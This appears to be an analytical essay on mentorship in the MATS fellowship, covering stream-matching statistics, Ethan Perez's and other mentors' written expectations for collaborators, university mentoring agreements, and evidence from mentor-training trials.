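Every Thursday morning the fellow and a teammate had just under an hour to present the week's experiments and plan new ones. The fellow found the feedback very valuable, but often "a little soul-crushing" when it showed that a full day had gone into something doomed from the start. The mentors also encouraged the pair to be faster and more ambitious. This doesn't contradict the testimonials, since a mentor can be both calm and demanding, but applicants who read only the testimonials would get a rather different impression from those who read only this account.

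In the retrospective, the fellow estimates working 10 to 12 hours each weekday and 2 to 8 over the weekend, which is at least 52 hours a week, compared with the 40 that MATS requires. The fellow usually worked from about 9am until 11pm or midnight, with breaks, and found this surprisingly sustainable because MATS took care of meals and other chores.

In a later note, however, the fellow wrote that most of the other participants they had since talked to disagreed with the estimate and thought the fellow had worked longer than average. The estimate is therefore better evidence about one person than about the program. The retrospective does suggest why people might work long hours without a mentor asking them to. It recommends that fellows without an established record work as hard as possible on the project because, it says, a good reference from the mentor is worth far more than time spent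 applying for jobs.

### How many fellows get the stream they wanted

MATS applicants rank the streams they apply to. *Stream–applicant matching* compares those rankings with where people ended up in summer 2026. It lists no author or publisher, but MATS staff or someone working for them probably wrote it, because it uses individual applicants' rankings and makes recommendations for the next round.

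Of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 40 (37%) joined their first-choice stream and 66 (61%) joined one of their top three. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, and the other 18 had no listed preference for the stream they joined. The analysis is inconsistent about why. According to one passage, such people had often not submitted a list, but according to another, none of the 18 had. If none had, it makes sense to exclude them, in which case 44% of the remaining 90 got their first choice and 73% got one of their top three. If some submitted a list but joined a stream that wasn't on it, they should be counted, and both percentages would be somewhat lower.

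The results cover only people who accepted. Some of the dozen or so who declined may have done so because they wanted a different stream. Anyone who listed only one stream and got into it also counts as getting their first choice.

More importantly, the figures measure whether the program met applicants' preferences at admission, not whether fellows and mentors suited each other afterwards. Applicants ranked streams before they had worked with the mentors, and in many cases before they knew what their project would be. A fellow could regret getting their first choice because they had misread its page, or be very happy with their fifth. In a joint stream such as Anthropic's, a fellow could also get their first choice of stream but be matched with a mentor they would not have chosen.

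The rankings also can't show whether the descriptions of supervision helped people choose. A famous mentor would attract plenty of first choices without describing their supervision, and many of those applicants would miss out because each stream ranked its own applicants and made offers from the top. For winter 2027, MATS used both sides' rankings in the final matching. Applicants to the empirical track, the program's largest, also had to pass one or two assessments before choosing specific streams.

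## Guides for people starting a project, and the evidence from universities

Some mentors have also written guides for people who have started a project with them or are about to. Unlike applicants reading a stream page, most of these readers have already chosen their mentor, so the guides mainly affect how mentor and mentee work together. They cover details that stream pages rarely do, such as what to put in a daily update or whether the mentor minds a cancelled meeting. The guides are public, so applicants can also read them before applying.

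### What Ethan Perez asks of collaborators

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez (2024) lists what his strong collaborators tend to do well and roughly weights each criterion. He wrote the list for his own kind of research, which relies on running many experiments on language models, and he excludes interpretability, Nanda's field. He gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly (the first two rows of the table).

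| Weight | Criterion | What doing it well looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Implementation speed | Discussing an idea one day and reporting the next day whether it worked |
| 25% | Getting things to work | Diagnosing failures, and succeeding with ideas that defeated other people |
| 10% | Day-to-day direction | Staying on track with a one-hour weekly meeting and Slack |
| 10% | High-level direction | Spotting a good project and building a prototype without asking first |
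| 5% | Clear communication | Posting results that others can understand quickly |
| 5% | Other | Helping teammates, taking feedback well, being open about problems |

Under these criteria, a collaborator who is doing really well has more results than fit in a weekly meeting of 30 or even 60 minutes, and has to pick out the ones that bear on a decision. They also propose next steps in order of priority, ideally better ones than Perez would have suggested, so that he mostly just approves them. Even someone who is unsure what to do next should bring a list of options, because people who know the project less well find it easier to rank options than to think of them.

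Nanda expects to spend his meetings using his judgment to help fellows, whereas Perez's ideal collaborator needs little such help. Perez doesn't expect that independence from beginners. When he has scoped someone's first project himself, he often sets the direction too, and gives more weight to execution. He would also give more weight to whatever a person is especially good at.

Perez describes the criteria as a target and admits that some are very hard to meet. After five years of research, he had only recently started to meet some of them himself, and he still didn't meet others. Six months into his research, he was "actively bad" at implementing things quickly. He thinks most people can become good or great by these standards with 6 to 18 months of deliberate practice. The main MATS program lasts less than three months, so by his estimate most beginners will finish it well short of the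 target, though the extension would give them time to reach it. Without these caveats, a new fellow could easily mistake the criteria for minimum requirements and conclude after a month that they were failing.

He argues for speed because researchers in this area have many reasonable-sounding ideas and can't tell in advance which will work. The fifth or twentieth idea may be the first to succeed, so someone who tries more ideas is more likely to find it, and gets better at choosing them along the way. He therefore advises keeping routine experiments under about 16 hours, so that people can run one overnight, read the results in the morning and set up the next during the day. This makes sense when experiments are cheap, but it would be poor advice for a fellow mentored by ARC or Abram Demski, whose work is mostly theoretical.

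A later guide, *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (Hughes and Perez, 2025), makes the demand for speed easier to meet. It repeats the 70% weight, describes the tools Hughes and Perez use, and comes with two collections of code. John Hughes, a MATS fellow in summer 2023 who went on to work with Perez, wrote most of it.

Perez also sets out default norms for projects he supervises outside Anthropic. He intends them for junior collaborators and says people with two or more first-author papers can work more independently. He wants collaborators to post an update after each full day of work, covering what they did, what they will do next, and anything slowing them down or worrying them. He may take one to seven days to reply on Slack, but he skims the updates to see whether anyone is stuck or wasting effort. He says full-time collaborators should probably also meet someone else on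 the project once a week.

Perez asks everyone to book an individual meeting with him at least every four weeks, even if they have nothing to discuss, because some problems don't come up in a group. In his experience people book too few meetings, and he has basically never had to ask anyone to book fewer. A fellow from another program, Astra, agreed in a comment that Perez's collaborators in both programs routinely underbooked meetings and undervalued "overcommunicating" with him. Presumably they didn't want to bother a busy person. A written guide seems well suited to this problem, since Perez can use it to tell everyone that he wants to hear from them more often. But the comment describes how collaborators had behaved up to then, so it can't show whether publishing the advice changed anything.

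### Rando's tips and Alex's adaptation

Javier Rando, another safety researcher at Anthropic, has compiled a document of what he learned from supervising and carrying out research projects. On his homepage, *AI Safety and Security*, he offers it to students and mentors and encourages them to share it. He links to it right after saying that he accepts Anthropic and MATS fellows on a rolling basis, so people can find it before they approach him.

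A supervisor called Alex, almost certainly Alexander Hägele of the Swiss university EPFL, adapted Rando's tips for his own students in *Tips to Make the Most Out of Your Project With Me*. Alex writes that he kept some tips, slightly adapted others and added new ones, but he doesn't mark which are which. His version is therefore a good guide to his own supervision but only a rough guide to Rando's.

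Alex has project ideas of his own but always asks students to bring theirs, and he offers to help turn vague ones into research. Once the project starts, his rule is "I make suggestions, you make decisions", because the student knows the details better and his suggestions may be completely wrong. He usually meets each student for 30 to 45 minutes a week, and he is happy for them to cancel if they have nothing to discuss or can settle things on Slack. He doesn't want students to use the meeting to list finished tasks or explain why they did little that week.

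He expects students to solve small problems themselves, such as bugs or setting up the computing cluster, because this is part of learning. If they are stuck on something big, or for a long time, such as a full day, he considers it his job to help. Giving a full day as an example is useful because a beginner told only to ask when stuck has to guess how long to wait. Perez tells people to ask "quickly and shamelessly" without specifying a time, but anyone who lists obstacles in a daily update will also ask within about a day.

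The two mentors offer similar amounts of meeting time but want students to use it differently. Perez hopes that an hour will feel too short, while Alex is glad to skip the meeting if the student doesn't need it. A student who moved from Alex to Perez and kept the same habits might post no updates for a week, leaving Perez to guess whether they were stuck. A student who moved from Perez to Alex might spend an evening making slides that Alex doesn't want.

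Perez and Alex also write about effort in different tones. Perez titles one piece of advice "Hard work pays off a lot". Alex writes that he usually doesn't work at weekends or late at night, and that the worst outcome would be for a student to feel pressured by him or the project. But Perez also warns about burnout, advises people to add hours only when it feels comfortable, and thinks most of his collaborators don't rest enough when they are ill, so the two disagree less than their tones suggest. Fellows may learn more about the expected pace from watching their mentors than from reading either guide. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, written by a fellow, describes many people in the program, "especially the Anthropic mentors", under the heading "The serious people are in War Mode", though it doesn't name Perez.

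Much of the difference probably comes from the setting. Alex supervises university students, some of whom do a project for course credit while taking classes or applying for jobs. He doesn't expect them to publish, since nobody can promise a publishable result, but he asks them to tell him if they need a paper for PhD applications. He also tells them that a project may change topic completely after several weeks. For a MATS fellow, three weeks is a quarter of the program, and a project without a result could weaken the case for an extension or a reference. A fellow would be unwise to assume that a MATS mentor is as relaxed about publication or changes of topic.

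In *Ten simple rules for developing a mentor–mentee expectations document* (2017), Kristyn Masters and Pamela Kreeger, biomedical engineers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, encourage mentors to borrow from someone else's guide if the original author agrees. But they also tell mentors to make sure that every statement they copy reflects how they actually supervise.

### Agreements that both sides fill in

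Perez and Alex both invite people to suggest changes, but each wrote his guide alone. Many universities instead use a mentoring agreement, or compact, which the mentor and mentee discuss or fill in together. The US National Academies, in *The Science of Effective Mentorship in STEMM* (2019), argue that mentors can't set expectations alone, because expectations should suit both people and change with their circumstances. They describe a compact as a set of mutual promises about the working relationship, without penalties. Either person can point to it later if the other breaks a promise. A written compact can also give every mentee the same information, whatever their research experience. That could help fellows who come to AI safety from software engineering or finance and have never had a research supervisor.

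The University of Colorado Boulder's *Mentoring Agreement* for summer research consists mostly of open questions. Mentor and mentee write down when the mentee should ask for help, what hours they expect, how they will handle time off, and what "physical, emotional, intellectual, or time boundaries" each has. Both sign the form, ideally after settling the answers in conversation. It covers working hours and some matters of temperament, which have no heading on MATS stream pages.

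Other universities use a questionnaire to start the conversation. In the University of Arizona's *Questionnaire for Aligning Expectations in Research Mentoring Relationships*, mentor and mentee rate 18 pairs of opposing statements from 1 to 6 to show which statement in each pair they prefer. The scale has no midpoint, and the instructions discourage writing in 3.5. They fill in the form separately, then meet to compare answers. Here are three of the pairs, with an estimate of where Perez and Alex would fall, based on their guides.

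| Statement at 1 | Statement at 6 | Perez | Alex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mentor plays a large part in deciding the research focus | The mentee selects it | Low for beginners | High |
| The mentee takes research problems to the mentor first | The mentee first tries to solve them, alone or with others | Fairly low | Middle |
| The mentor checks regularly that the mentee is working and finishing tasks | The mentee works independently and asks for help when needed | Low | High |

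The numbers matter less than the reasons behind them, since two people can both choose 2 and mean different things. The instructions also warn mentors not to present their own answers as the right ones. This may be hard for mentors who have already published a guide. A fellow who has read Perez's norms knows roughly what he would answer, and may be tempted to agree in order to get a good reference. The exercise would work better if the mentor asked about the fellow's preferences before discussing the guide.

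The form began in Sydney and changed as it passed between universities, with later revisions by people in Adelaide, California and Wisconsin. The University of Pennsylvania's *Questionnaire for Aligning Expectations in New Mentoring Relationships*, an earlier version, has 15 pairs of statements and a scale from 1 to 4. One statement is that mentees should "not have to account for where time is spent", which closely matches Alex's view. The equivalent statement in the Arizona version is about asking for help when needed.

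Both versions are meant for relationships that last years, and the instructions suggest repeating the exercise every year. Fellows could skip some items, such as who finds funding until the mentee graduates. They would need to complete the rest in the first week, before they had seen how the mentor works, so it could be useful to repeat the exercise a few weeks later.

### Whether written agreements help

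Masters and Kreeger make the strongest claims for a written document. They recommend showing it to people before they join a laboratory, so both sides can avoid "a hiring mismatch". They also expect it to reduce conflict afterwards. One of their examples is a student who wants regular feedback but joins a hands-off mentor. They base these claims on their own experience and report no test of them.

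The National Academies are more cautious, treating the wide use of compacts as evidence of "possible merit" and warning that using a tool doesn't guarantee success. The closest thing to evidence in their discussion of such tools is that postdoctoral researchers who used individual development plans, which set out career goals, reported greater satisfaction and productivity. But those plans aren't agreements about daily supervision, and the correlation may arise because organised or well-supported researchers are more likely to have one.

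For a Canadian survey, *A National Survey of Mentoring Practices for Young Investigators*, Mottillo, Boyle and colleagues (2016) wrote to 442 early-career researchers in heart and lung health, from graduate students to new faculty, and analysed 172 complete responses. Only 27 respondents had signed a mentoring agreement. Of these, 15 (56%) found it beneficial, though with so few people the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 37% and 72%. Of the 142 without an agreement, 40 (28%) thought one would help.

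People who had agreements rated them more highly than people without them expected to, but they may have been keener on the idea from the start. Respondents said an agreement wouldn't help unless someone made sure both sides kept to it. The survey measured opinions of agreements and did not compare how well mentoring went with and without them.

The same survey offers some indirect support for discussing expectations. A third of respondents said their mentoring didn't meet their needs, but only 14.5% would not choose the same mentor again. Many of the dissatisfied respondents therefore seem to have wanted different mentoring from the same mentor, and a conversation might have helped them get it.

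*A research education program model to prepare a highly qualified workforce* describes a summer program in biomedical research that is closer to MATS in length. Before the research began, each trainee and mentor completed an expectations agreement at a meeting that the program director attended. The program made 51 matches and called its matching successful. The director might have contributed as much to that success as the form did, since trainees and mentors could bring the director problems they couldn't resolve. A research manager could do the same job in MATS.

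### Trials of mentor training

Researchers have tested training for mentors much more rigorously than mentoring agreements. In the largest of these training trials, *Training Mentors of Clinical and Translational Research Scholars* (2014), Pfund, House and colleagues enrolled 283 pairs of mentors and mentees at 16 medical research centers. They randomly assigned 144 of the mentors to eight hours of training and the rest to none. In the training, groups discussed case studies and made plans to improve their mentoring, and aligning expectations was one of six topics. Seven of the centers already used mentoring contracts, but the researchers randomized mentors within each center, so the trial can't show whether contracts helped.

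Three months after the training, trained mentors rated their overall skill 0.40 points higher than before on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.18 for untrained mentors. For aligning expectations, the gains were 0.45 and 0.14. The training therefore added only about 0.2 points overall and 0.3 on expectations, and some of that difference may reflect mentors wanting to believe that eight hours of training had improved their skills.

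The mentees' ratings are more convincing because 93% of the mentees didn't know which group their mentor was in. Mentees rated their mentors before and after the trial, and the improvement did not differ significantly between the two groups (P = 0.20). At the end, the researchers also asked mentees to re-rate their mentor's skill at the start, and compared this with the final rating. On this measure, mentees of trained mentors saw more improvement, both overall (0.35 points against 0.16) and on expectations (0.48 against 0.21). In interviews, 44% of the mentees of trained mentors noticed at least two positive changes in their mentor, against 24% of the other mentees.

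Asking people to look back can be sensible, since mentees may understand better by the end what good mentoring involves, but it relies on memory. Faulty memory should affect both groups about equally, so the result is still some evidence, though it would be more persuasive if the ordinary before-and-after ratings agreed with it. Pfund and colleagues did not establish whether mentees published more or had better careers.

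A smaller trial, *A randomized controlled pilot study* (Weber-Main, Shanedling and colleagues, 2019), assigned 59 mentors at the University of Minnesota to either about six and a half hours of online study and workshops or a two-page tip sheet. After three months, the trained mentors rated their skills 0.85 points higher than before on a five-point scale, compared with 0.17 for those given the tip sheet. Among those who answered, 18 of 25 trained mentors and 7 of 24 mentors with the tip sheet said they had changed how they mentor. Several had started paying more attention to expectations at the beginning of the relationship.

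Of these trials, this one comes closest to comparing a document with training, and the document did much worse. But the sheet gave mentors general advice, whereas an expectations document tells mentees about one particular mentor. The trial also had no group that received nothing, so the sheet's own effect is unknown. All the ratings came from mentors who knew which group they were in.

Training might well help MATS mentors, some of whom are new to supervision. The mentors in the larger trial had an average of 15 years' experience and still reported some benefit. But they had volunteered, and busy researchers who would rather not attend might gain less. MATS would need to train mentors before a cohort arrives, because the medical centers spread their sessions over five weeks on average and the researchers then waited three months to measure the results, by which time a 12-week fellowship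 would be over.

Eight hours of training is also a lot to ask of these mentors. It is two-thirds of the time a mentor spends with one fellow over the program at the MATS minimum of an hour a week, though mentors who return for later cohorts would need the training only once. A mentor and fellow could compare answers to the Arizona questionnaire in a single meeting, but neither trial tested whether that would improve their work together.
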